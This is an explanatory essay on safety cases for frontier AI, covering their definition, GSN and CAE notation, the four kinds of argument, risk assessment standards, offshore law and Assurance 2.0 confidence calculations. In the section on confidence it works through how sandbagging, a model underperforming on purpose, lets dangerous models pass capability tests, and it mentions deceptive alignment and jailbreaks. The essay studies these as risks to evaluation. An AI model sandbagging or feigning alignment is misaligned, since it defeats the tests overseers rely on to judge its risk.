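# Safety cases for AI: framework or technique, and how far they depend on their evidence

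## What a safety case is

A safety case is an argument, laid out step by step and backed by evidence, for the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, chemical works and railways write safety cases to obtain permission to operate, and since 2024 researchers, governments and some AI developers have tried to apply the practice to AI models. It is less clear whether a safety case assesses risk itself or only arranges what other methods have found. Two publications with the same first author, Marie Buhl, describe it differently. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls it "a framework for assessing and communicating about the safety of a system", while *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), an article for the UK's AI Security Institute,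 calls it "a widely used technique". A technique for assessing risk ought to yield findings of its own, such as a danger that nobody had noticed or an estimate of how likely it is, whereas a framework holds findings from other methods and its conclusion can be only as good as they are.

### The definition and its parts

Most writers borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, which sets terms for the Ministry's contractors. The standard defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated application in a stated environment.

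The top-level claim of a safety case is that the system is safe. This is too broad to test directly, so the author breaks it into sub-claims, narrower statements that must be true for the claim above them to be true. Evidence supports the lowest sub-claims, and may be a test result, an analysis, a record or an expert's judgement. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and the Ministry requires it to demonstrate that the evidence is sufficient. Even excellent test reports would not qualify as a safety case without an explanation of why they are sufficient.

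In a safety case, "safe" means that any remaining risk is tolerable and that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The stated use and setting matter just as much, because a model that is safe behind a company's own website may not be safe once anyone can download and retrain it.

The Ministry treats risk assessment as a set of tasks separate from the safety case. Contractors must identify and analyse hazards and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and the results then go into the safety case. Yet ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry's guidance to its own project teams, lists the central place of risk assessment in safety cases as one reason to prefer them. Both sides of the opening question therefore have some support in the practice of a single ministry.

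Buhl and colleagues divide the definition into four components for use with AI: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives must define "safe enough" in terms of outcomes, so a company does not meet them merely by testing its model with the best available methods. In their sketch of a case for a large AI model, risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give the example of a 0.1% limit on the chance of catastrophe over the whole period of use, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths. For a model in use for one year, the second limit is ten thousand times as lenient as the first. Both figures are illustrations, but evidence that meets the second limit could fall far short of the first.

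Buhl and colleagues describe the arguments and evidence much as the Ministry does, but they also count mathematical models, formal proofs and records of a company's internal procedures as evidence. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. In their example, an imaginary model is open to anyone with a free account, and the case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and from software built around the model. Once the gains exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

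The burden of proof is on the developer. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides.

### A small example

Suppose that a company wants to offer an AI assistant to the public on a chat website. (The company and its figures are imaginary.) A hazard is a potential source of harm. The Ministry defines it as a physical situation or state of a system that may lead to an accident, which fits physical equipment better than a chatbot, but the idea still applies. The hazard here is that the assistant will give someone with no training in biology the practical help they need to make a dangerous pathogen. A full safety case would cover many hazards, but this example covers only one.

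The company's top-level claim is that the assistant is safe enough, with respect to biological weapons, to offer on the website for one year. Two sub-claims support this. The first is that the company's testers have found the realistic ways an untrained user could get help making such a weapon, and the evidence is a report from outside biologists. The second is that the assistant cannot give useful help in any of these ways, and the evidence is a test of 200 problems in laboratory work, of which the assistant solved 62. The company had decided beforehand that 100 would be cause for concern. The test uses these problems because it would be dangerous to test directly whether the assistant can help make a weapon. Clymer and colleagues call such substitutes proxy tasks, and one of their examples also sets the threshold at half the questions answered correctly.

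Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, and two notations are common. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, in the 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its rules. Claims appear as "goals". A "strategy" states how a goal breaks down into lower goals. At the foot of the diagram stand "solutions", which are references to evidence; Adelard, a British safety consultancy, gives a hardware reliability report as an example. Other boxes hold context and assumptions. An assumption, in the blunt wording of Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, the manual of a drawing tool, is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In words, the company's diagram reads:

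- Goal 1: The assistant is safe enough, as regards biological weapons, to offer on the website for one year.
- Context for Goal 1: The exact version of the model, and the terms on which the public can use it.
- Assumption for Goal 1: Nobody will train the model further during the year.
- Strategy: Argue over each way in which an untrained user could get the help.
  - Goal 2: The testers have found the realistic ways.
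    - Solution: The biologists' report.
  - Goal 3: The assistant cannot give useful help in any of those ways.
    - Solution: The test report (62 of 200 problems solved, with 100 as the level of concern).

Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, is the other notation. The worked example in the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, guidance on safety cases for military aircraft, follows its pattern. Goals become claims and solutions become evidence, but between a claim and its support the author places an "argument", a box that explains why the support is good enough. Buhl and colleagues point out that the word changes its meaning here. In GSN the argument is the whole hierarchy of claims, while in CAE it is the justification for a single step. The company's case now reads:

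- Claim 1: The assistant is safe enough, as regards biological weapons, to offer on the website for one year.
- Argument for Claim 1: If the testers have found the realistic ways of getting help, and the assistant fails at all of them, the remaining risk is acceptable.
  - Claim 2: The testers have found the realistic ways.
    - Argument: The biologists know the field well enough to recognise a serious omission.
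    - Evidence: The biologists' report.
  - Claim 3: The assistant cannot give useful help in any of those ways.
    - Argument: The 200 problems cover the skills that an untrained user would need, so an assistant that solves fewer than half of them is of no real use.
    - Evidence: The test report.

The argument under Claim 3 is probably the weakest point in the case, and the GSN version has no box for it. A careful author could add one, as a further goal or a justification, but the basic notation doesn't require it. The choice of diagram can therefore affect what a reviewer notices, but not the 62, which came from the test, or the 100, which someone at the company had to choose. Authors may also attach probabilities to the boxes, but they need a source for those too.

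A defeater is a reason which, if true, would break the link between a piece of evidence and the claim it supports. For example, the testers may have given the assistant each problem only once, in plain words, when a patient user with better prompts would have got 120 right answers. The score of 62 would still be an accurate record of the test, and the assistant might still be harmless, but the company would no longer have grounds to say so. It could respond by training a copy of the model on worked solutions and testing it again, the check that Clymer and colleagues favour. If the copy still fails, the defeater is much weaker but not ruled out, because the training data may have been too thin, or the model may be able to solve the problems by a method not in the worked solutions.

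Some authors use "defeater" more widely. In the machine-readable version of GSN from fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater can challenge any element of the diagram, including the context and the assumptions. For example, it could challenge the company's assumption that nobody will train the model further, because an employee with access to the model, or someone who stole it, could do so in an afternoon.

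### From nuclear plants to AI models

The history usually begins with British nuclear power. A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to the first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Regulatory reform*, an article from the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the concept of a safety case to the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which consolidated the earlier law. Under the conditions of licences granted under that Act, ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, now requires operators to have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) links the spread of the practice to two later disasters, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The older approach was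 to check a design against fixed rules, which critics said gave companies little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. The Ministry of Defence made a similar change in January 2005 with the third issue of its safety standard. Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes it as a move from mandatory processes towards goals, with suppliers left to justify their systems through safety cases. Makers of self-driving cars were also using safety cases before work on them for general-purpose AI models took shape in 2024. Clymer and colleagues published their paper in March of that year. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*, which uses the Ministry's definition, names Anthropic and Google DeepMind as two developers with plans for safety cases, and acknowledges that nobody could yet build a full one for models much more advanced than those of the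 day.

### Four kinds of argument

The imaginary company based its argument on what its assistant could not do. Clymer and colleagues count that as one of four kinds of argument, which they introduce with four reasons a robber might not steal a diamond: he is an infant, he is in jail, he is a person who does not steal, or the head of the security firm assures us that the diamond is secure.

The infant stands for inability, meaning that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The evidence is that the model fails proxy tasks even after training meant to bring out its full ability, along with some reason to think the testers were about as resourceful as the people who might misuse the model.

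Jail corresponds to a control argument, which is that the system might cause harm if left free but cannot do so under the restrictions placed on it. The evidence is that a red team tries to get past the restrictions, using the best strategies it can find, and fails.

A trustworthiness argument starts from a larger concession, that the system could cause the harm even as things stand. The argument is that it will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. Supporting this requires tests of behaviour across a wide range of circumstances and reasons to believe that the behaviour will persist in use. The second is harder to provide, because millions of users may try things that the testers never tried, and an input that triggers a disastrous response may be too rare to appear in testing but still occur in use.

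Under deference, the decision-makers rely on an AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe. They need evidence that the adviser's judgements are at least as reliable as those of human experts, and that it reports them honestly.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four kinds of argument in this order as their systems grow more powerful. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical today and potentially strong, but weak in "scalability", because the argument stops working for very capable systems. A system able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that an inability argument must rule out. None of the sixteen example arguments in their survey gets the top rating for all three of practicality, strength and scalability.

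The later kinds of argument also depend on the earlier ones. A control argument has the same structure as an inability argument, with the restrictions added to the setting, so it is open to the same doubt about whether the testers tried hard enough. Deferring to an adviser first requires a trustworthiness argument for that adviser, based on evidence that people can still judge for themselves.

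## Whether a safety case is a framework or a technique

The same question came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk. Jan Wehner had posted about whether AI safety cases deserve more effort, and a commenter who had spent ten years in the oil and gas industry asked how they had become so popular when ISO 31010, an international standard, lists 30 techniques for assessing risk. The commenter guessed that somebody had suggested safety cases and the rest of the field had gone along, because a safety case is only text, is easy to understand and requires no knowledge of hazards, events or consequences.

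Another reader objected that almost nothing on the list does the same job as a safety case. Brainstorming is on the list, for example, but it isn't an alternative to a safety case. Wehner then described safety cases as a "meta-framework" that can hold many kinds of evidence, including the results of other techniques. One AI safety case, for instance, draws on the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see each other's answers between rounds. Wehner also suggested that safety cases appeal to AI researchers because they are flexible, allow a claim about the overall level of risk, and may require less understanding of the system than other techniques do.

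The commenter accepted the points about flexibility and understanding but not the one about overall risk. Engineers routinely estimate risk in numbers, for example to show that the chance of a death is below one in ten thousand, and some researchers already do so for AI. But the commenter adopted the idea of a meta-framework, and concluded that the quality of a safety case depends on its evidence. The quality of that evidence depends on whether people chose suitable techniques and applied them well.

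### Where the listed techniques fit

Risk assessment has three stages. Identification means finding out what could go wrong. Analysis means working out how bad and how likely the consequences would be, then combining the two into a level of risk. Evaluation means deciding whether that level is acceptable. Engineers treat reducing the risk as a separate activity that comes afterwards.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is used mainly to identify hazards. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each part of a design. On a gas platform, considering "more pressure" in a pipe might lead the team to identify a possible leak that nobody had thought of.

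Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and works back through the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose a fire on the platform requires a gas leak, a spark, and the failure of either the gas detector or the shut-off valve. Using imaginary figures, suppose the yearly chance of a leak is 1%, the chance of a spark is 10%, the detector fails 2% of the time, and the valve fails 3% of the time. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one device fails is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or 0.0494. The yearly chance of a fire is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.0494, about one in 20,000.

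A Bayesian network also deals with likelihood. It links causes to effects and allows an analyst to update the probabilities when new information arrives, such as a report that the detector failed its last inspection. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), a national edition with the same text as the international standard, rates how well each technique suits each stage:

| Technique | Identification | Analysis: consequence | Analysis: likelihood | Analysis: level of risk | Evaluation |
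|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | strong | applicable | no | no | no |
| Delphi method | strong | no | no | no | no |
| Fault tree analysis | applicable | no | strong | applicable | applicable |
| Bayesian networks | no | no | strong | no | strong |

The ratings are only guidance. For example, experts can use the Delphi method to estimate a likelihood, even though its only recommended use in the table is identification. But none of the four techniques is rated "strong" for every stage, so a complete assessment usually requires several.

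The reader who replied to the commenter was also right that safety cases are not on the list. IEC's *Risk management* (2019), the second edition of the standard, describes 42 techniques in ten groups, and a safety case is not one of them. (The commenter's figure of 30 may come from the first edition, of 2009, since the revision added techniques.)

This doesn't settle the question, because the standard covers only a selection of techniques, and one of its ten groups is for recording and reporting. That group includes the risk register, a record of known risks and what people are doing about them. A risk register doesn't measure anything, so if it counts as a technique, a safety case could too. The table of stages has no row for the register. A safety case would probably have no row either, because engineers use it throughout an assessment rather than to carry out a single stage.

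The commenter had the stronger argument about overall risk. The fault tree above produces the kind of figure that Wehner thought most techniques could not provide. A safety case for the platform might include the claim that the yearly chance of a fire is below one in 10,000, but calculating that number would require a fault tree or a similar method. The safety case would add the reasoning that connects the numbers for fire and every other hazard to a claim about the platform as a whole.

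### Safety cases in oil and gas

The commenter had never heard of safety cases in ten years in the industry, although British law has required them offshore for decades. *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006), published by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the requirement to Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. His central recommendation was to require the operator or owner of every offshore installation to prepare a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The commenter may have worked onshore or in another country.

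The current law for most British waters is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). An operator must submit a production platform's safety case at least six months before work begins, unless the regulator allows less time, and may not start until the regulator has accepted it. The operator must review the safety case at least every five years and revise it before any material change to the platform. If the regulator orders a revision and then finds the result unacceptable, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must stop work. The operator also needs an accepted revision before dismantling a fixed platform.

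The same regulations require knowledge of hazards and consequences, contrary to the guess that a safety case needs none. A safety case must contain enough detail to demonstrate that the operator has identified "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident", has assessed the likelihood and consequences of every major accident risk, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control those risks. The regulation that sets out these duties does not require HAZOP or fault trees, but an operator who had used no such technique would have little to put in the document. Offshore law therefore treats a safety case as a framework that the operator must fill in.

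### Four things with one name

Writers describe safety cases in very different terms. Buhl and colleagues call them a technique in their article for the AI Security Institute. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) calls them "a method of presenting safety evidence", which is closer to a format. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use both "seminal technique" and "structured frameworks" within two pages of *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from the University of York. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, also from York, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety case is above all a "shared mindset" and that anyone who sees only the written report has missed the point.

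Much of this disagreement disappears once one separates four meanings of the term:

- The document, which sets out the claims, the argument and the evidence, and which a reviewer can read and reject.
- The notation, such as GSN or CAE, in which the author draws the argument.
- The process of finding and controlling hazards, which begins before anyone builds the system and ends when it goes out of service.
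- The regulatory regime, in which an operator may not proceed until an authority has accepted the document.

The document and the notation are frameworks, since neither is a way to estimate how likely a fire is. The process includes risk assessment techniques, so anyone who uses "safety case" to mean the process can reasonably say that a safety case assesses risk. The regime is a set of legal duties and powers, and neither "framework" nor "technique" fits it well. The AI Security Institute's article uses the word "technique" but mostly describes the document, while the York authors usually mean the process.

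Habli and colleagues take the broadest view of what a safety case for AI should cover. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument has four parts, which cover ethics, the wider system in which the AI works, single-purpose models and general-purpose models. They argue that recent work on the most capable models has concentrated on what a model can do, in isolation from any particular use. But even if a model can help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, harm still requires a person who wants to cause it and can get the materials.

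One of their examples is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. A doctor needs to know that it will not recommend a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high. An engineer can claim to have trained the system with a penalty for that mistake. Neither claim is much use without the other, and the safety case connects them. The BIG argument helps an author see the need to test the penalty and measure the harm to patients, but it doesn't do either itself.

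### Two tests

A technique for assessing risk should produce a finding that its inputs do not contain. A fault tree does this in the sense that nobody knew the figure of one in 20,000 before calculating it, though a very strict reading would exclude fault trees because the figure follows by arithmetic from the chances of the separate faults. A HAZOP meets the requirement more easily, since the team may identify a hazard that nobody had noted beforehand.

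A safety case does less well. The imaginary company in the previous section put a score of 62 and a threshold of 100 into its safety case and got no new figure out. Writing the case could still have revealed a gap in the evidence. In the CAE version, the company had to justify its choice of problems, and an honest author might then have realised that nobody had checked whether the problems covered the right skills. But to learn anything more about the assistant itself, the company would have to run another study.

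Joshua Clymer, first author of *Safety Cases*, gives the approach somewhat more credit. Thinking about safety cases drew his attention to faults too rare to appear in tests, and he concluded that developers may have to rely on a varied set of models whose faults do not coincide. That is an insight about risk, though only experiments could show how common such faults are. By this test, a safety case is mainly a framework that sometimes prompts good questions.

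The result is different if one asks whether a person can build a safety case badly from sound inputs. The imaginary company did this when it made a top-level claim about the whole public but supported it with sub-claims about untrained users only. A user with a degree in microbiology might need less help, or a different kind of help, and the case doesn't address that user. Even if the biologists' report were excellent and the test score accurate, the top-level claim would not follow, because the mistake is in how the claim was broken down.

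An author can also fail to look hard enough for defeaters. Suppose the company gives the assistant web search halfway through the year. The old test report is still accurate, but it describes the assistant without web search. An author who thinks of the model as unchanged may never ask whether the report still supports the claim. Confirmation bias makes this kind of oversight more likely, because the author usually works for the company that wants to release the product.

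Completeness is even harder to judge, since it concerns what is missing. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates meant to make this easier. It sorts the parts of a safety case into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, and provides patterns for problems that recur with AI. It also proposes a software tool that would import the results of a risk assessment to determine which claims a case needs. Another tool would let an outside reviewer check the finished case for gaps and inconsistencies.

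Templates of this kind should help authors who would otherwise forget a whole type of claim. They are less help with a hazard that the original assessment missed, because the hazard would be missing from the claims too, and a reviewer who compared the claims with the assessment would find no mismatch.

Many AI systems do work for which there is no agreed right answer, so in one of the patterns the developer argues that the new system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. They observe that nobody formally certified many of the older systems used for comparison. If the old way of working was poor, even a perfectly accurate comparison could support a bad conclusion.

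The technique view therefore has substance, because breaking down claims, searching for defeaters and checking for completeness are skills that people can be bad at. Buhl and colleagues' open questions about AI safety cases include how to word the top-level claim, which notation works best and how to quantify confidence. Better test results would not settle any of these. The forum commenter was right that a safety case depends on its evidence, but a safety case with good evidence can still be poor.

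### The York objection

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers adopted the format of the safety case without most of the process behind it. Safety engineers first identify hazards, then decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to remove or reduce the hazards, and record what they did. They describe and justify this work in the safety case, which they keep up to date until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues complain that in much of the AI literature, a model counts as safe to release because its developer tested it at the end and found no problems. They compare this with aviation, where engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development.

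If this is right, it also weakens the reason for using safety cases at all. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both appeal to the use of safety cases in dangerous industries, but the record of those industries is poor evidence for a version that omits the methods those industries relied on.

The York authors want developers to start much earlier. Before training a model, a company could consider whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read, or whether to change the training data to limit dangerous knowledge. It would keep a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions taken against them. A "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

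The sketch of how this might work covers two hazardous events. In one, a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer cannot remove all the relevant information from the training data because there is too much data. So it trains the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests, then adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The other event is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The sketch sets out controls for both events during development, at release and afterwards. It is useful as a plan, but it includes no new measurements and so cannot show that the extra work would make a model safer.

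The best reply from the AI side comes from an article by Benjamin Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute. It describes a developer working on an "evolving safety case throughout the development cycle". Engineers consult the safety case when deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help stealing money from a bank. After release, when someone publishes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards), staff use it again to judge whether the existing protection is enough. Both uses go beyond a single check before release.

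Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that a longer paper by Hilton and others also covers steps during development, but they find it short on detail. They particularly object to a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. This disagreement seems smaller than their tone suggests. A company could write separate but linked safety cases for training and release, just as an offshore operator first sends the regulator a design notification and must then take account of the regulator's comments in the later safety case.

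The other side has a better defence in the nature of AI models. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas aircraft engineers work to precise specifications. A company may have good records of the texts it removed from the training data, but it has to test the trained model to learn whether the removal worked. Late tests will therefore probably matter more in AI than in aviation, however early the developer starts. The York authors themselves expect many quantitative engineering methods to work poorly for AI.

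A company should still start the work early, because if it first considers a hazard when the model is ready, changing the training data will be very expensive. The York authors are right about when to begin, but it is less clear that the methods they recommend would supply the evidence that AI developers lack.

### What depends on the answer

The label affects what reviewers check. A reviewer who regards a safety case purely as a framework would naturally inspect the test reports and trust the structure that holds them. That reviewer would have approved the imaginary company's case, despite the missing microbiologist. A reviewer who regards it as a technique would also ask how the author divided up the claim, which objections the author considered, and where the list of hazards came from. These questions call for different expertise, since someone good at testing models may have no practice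 in analyzing arguments.

Lawmakers face a similar choice. A law that only told AI developers to submit a safety case would require a document with a certain structure. The offshore regulations also require the operator to identify every major hazard and assess its likelihood and consequences, and they allow the regulator to stop work if the result is inadequate. A country that adopted the term "safety case" without these rules could not expect the same protection.

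For developers, the main consequence is that a safety case does not replace the techniques in ISO 31010, although the commenter had asked why AI researchers chose one over the other. A developer that writes a safety case still has to find the hazards, estimate how likely they are and decide what level of risk is acceptable. It needs a method for each of these, from the standard or from AI research. Without such methods, it can still produce a document with claims, arguments and a diagram, but the evidence at the bottom of the diagram will be little more than opinion.

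## How confidence in the conclusion depends on the evidence

The forum commenter's view that a safety case is only as good as its evidence can be stated exactly. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, so validity gives no protection against a false premise. Someone who is 90% sure of a premise cannot use the argument to justify more than 90% confidence in the conclusion, however well the argument is structured. Doubt about the evidence carries over to the top-level claim and adds to the doubt from every other part of the argument.

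### Four examples with imaginary figures

Suppose a developer's top-level claim is true exactly when three sub-claims are all true, and reviewers' confidence in them is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. If the sub-claims are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the others fail, confidence in the top-level claim is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.84. That leaves roughly a one in six chance that it is false, even though reviewers were at least 90% confident in each sub-claim.

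Real sub-claims are seldom independent, because they often share a team and a budget. The reviewers can still set limits on the probability of the top-level claim. It cannot be higher than that of the least certain sub-claim, which is 0.90. It is lowest if the failures never coincide, because the doubts of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 then add up to 0.17, leaving 0.83. More work on the sub-claim at 0.98 could raise the lower limit slightly but not the upper limit, so the developer should probably spend its money on the sub-claim at 0.90.

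The meaning of a test result also depends on facts outside the test report. Suppose reviewers think, before testing, that a model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability. The test misses 10% of the models that have the ability and clears 95% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability, and 20 of them would pass. Of the 800 without it, 760 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 780 chance of having the ability, or about 2.6%.

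Now suppose that 30% of capable models would pass the test by sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. That accounts for 60 of the 200 capable models, and another 14 pass because the test misses 10% of the remaining 140. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to 74 in 834, or 8.9%. The safety case has the same claims, diagram and test report as before, but the risk is more than three times as high. A reviewer can't tell from the argument whether real models sandbag, because only experiments can show that.

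Evidence can also be accurate but too limited to support a claim. Suppose a red team, people assigned to find failures, sends a safeguard n independent requests and the safeguard blocks every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of blocking all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if the safeguard blocks all of 3,000 requests, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million requests, all blocked.

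Engineers faced this problem long before AI. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate that supporting a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take about 115,000 years of failure-free testing. That is about a billion hours, and by the formula above, 95% confidence would take three times as long. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers look for the requests most likely to get through, so even three million ordinary requests could give a poor estimate of how the safeguard would perform against them.

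Combining tests can reduce the chance of missing a dangerous model, but the benefit depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose two tests each miss 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous models get past both tests. If the tests share a flaw, they may miss the same models, and the combined miss rate can be as high as 10%, no better than with one test.

Sandbagging can easily undermine several tests at once. Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds a second test of the same accuracy, and the two are independent except that a sandbagging model passes both. Passing the second test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 8.9% to 7.8%. Without sandbagging, it would have lowered that chance from 2.6% to 0.3%.

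Combining tests complicates the critique, because several pieces of evidence that separately support the same claim can justify more confidence in it than any one of them would alone. But this gain depends on the tests being independent, and the developer needs evidence of that too.

### Gaps that better evidence would not fill

The critique also has a limit, because a safety case can fail even when the evidence for every sub-claim is perfect. Suppose a developer lists ten hazards and has perfect evidence that it has dealt with each, so every sub-claim has a probability of 1. The model could still cause harm through an eleventh hazard that nobody thought of. The fault would lie in the step from "we have dealt with the listed hazards" to "the system is safe", which is valid only if the list is complete.

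The completeness of the hazard analysis is logically another premise, which the developer should have stated and supported, but a better test of the model would not support it. Reviewers would have to look at how people searched for hazards and who took part. Lee and colleagues describe complete hazard analysis as a foundation of traditional safety cases, but a shaky one for AI models, whose abilities developers discover only after training.

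Evidence may also be sound but have little to do with the claim, as the imaginary company's results for untrained users had little to do with a microbiologist. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a subtler example from software. Testers may want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as old debugging routines that a fault could activate, by measuring how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. If they measure this on the code as programmers wrote it, rather than on the compiled version that runs, a condition for using the result has failed. The result then adds no confidence in the claim, even if the testers did everything else correctly.

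Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers who developed GSN, made the point that argument and evidence each fail without the other. *Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues including Kelly, says that when a safety case has both, the developer can work out from the argument why each item of evidence is necessary, and a reviewer can check whether the whole set is enough.

### Assurance 2.0

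In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of SRI International, set out a stricter version of CAE, meant to make safety case authors state premises that usually stay hidden. They write of "assurance cases", a broader term that also covers properties such as security. Their standard is "indefeasible" justification, meaning reviewers are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Work on the safety case can stop when it meets this standard.

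In many safety cases, the sub-claims merely suggest that the claim above them is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to guarantee it wherever possible, so that the whole argument comes close to a proof in ordinary language. They allow only five kinds of step:

- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a more precise one.
- Substitution moves from a claim about one property or description of the system to a claim about another.
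- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by component or by hazard.
- Calculation works out one value from several others.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence for it.

A step in the argument usually comes with a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step is sound. When an author splits a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the developer has identified all the hazards and considered their combinations. The author has to support this like any other claim, so a reviewer who suspects that a hazard is missing can challenge that side-claim.

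Assurance 2.0 does not find hazards that the hazard analysis missed. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent years improving the framework, deliberately keep hazard analysis outside the argument, which only cites evidence that a competent team did the analysis by accepted methods. They strongly support the framework view, writing that a safety case presents the reasons why a system is safe but "cannot create these reasons", which must come from the way people conceived and designed it. They warn that it may be impossible to discover such reasons afterwards for AI systems, because these lack the kind of structure and design that could provide them.

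An author normally introduces evidence in two steps, first claiming "something measured" and then using that claim to support "something useful". For the imaginary company with the chat assistant, the measured claim would be that the assistant solved 62 of 200 problems, and the useful claim would be that it cannot give an untrained user real help with a pathogen. Most of the doubt is about whether the first claim supports the second.

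Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring how much difference the evidence makes, because the probability of the claim given the evidence isn't enough to show that the evidence is strong. Reviewers who were already 99% sure of a claim would still be 99% sure after a worthless test. One such measure, Good's measure, divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. In the imaginary ability test, a harmless model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous one 10%, so the ratio is 9.5. With sandbagging, a dangerous model passes 37% of the time and the ratio drops to about 2.6. If the evidence is weighty enough, the rest of the argument treats the claim as true. There is no universal threshold for this, so users of the method must choose one.

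Once the case is built, its authors and reviewers challenge it. They record each defeater with the answer to it, partly so that a later reviewer with the same worry doesn't have to start again. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier manifesto for the approach, leaves plain errors of reasoning out of the record because restricting the argument to fixed kinds of step should prevent them.

Evidence can leave some doubts unresolved. For example, engineers may have good evidence that a system needs to tolerate only two faults on any mission, but a third fault is still possible. Somebody then has to estimate how likely and how serious a third fault would be, and deliberately decide whether to accept the risk. Estimating probabilities for the whole argument comes last, and only if the case has passed the other checks.

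### A trial on a cyberattack case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a published template for an inability argument. The template's top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It has two sub-claims, that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

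Nobody can test a model's skill at kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues filled in this part with hypothetical details, in which the developer claims it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days: one for detection, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. This works only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, and Assurance 2.0 required Barrett and colleagues to state that condition as a side-claim. They also attached the defeaters that attacks sometimes go unnoticed for long periods, and that a company might ignore its emergency protocol under pressure even if it had tested the protocol successfully.

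They assumed probabilities of 0.6 for timely detection, 0.9 for timely revision and 0.8 for a timely shutdown, with further values for the side-claims. Multiplying these gave a confidence of 0.2 in the seven-day claim. A more cautious calculation, subtracting the sum of all the doubts from 1, gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0. Being 95% confident in this fragment alone would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, and a full safety case would have many more components.

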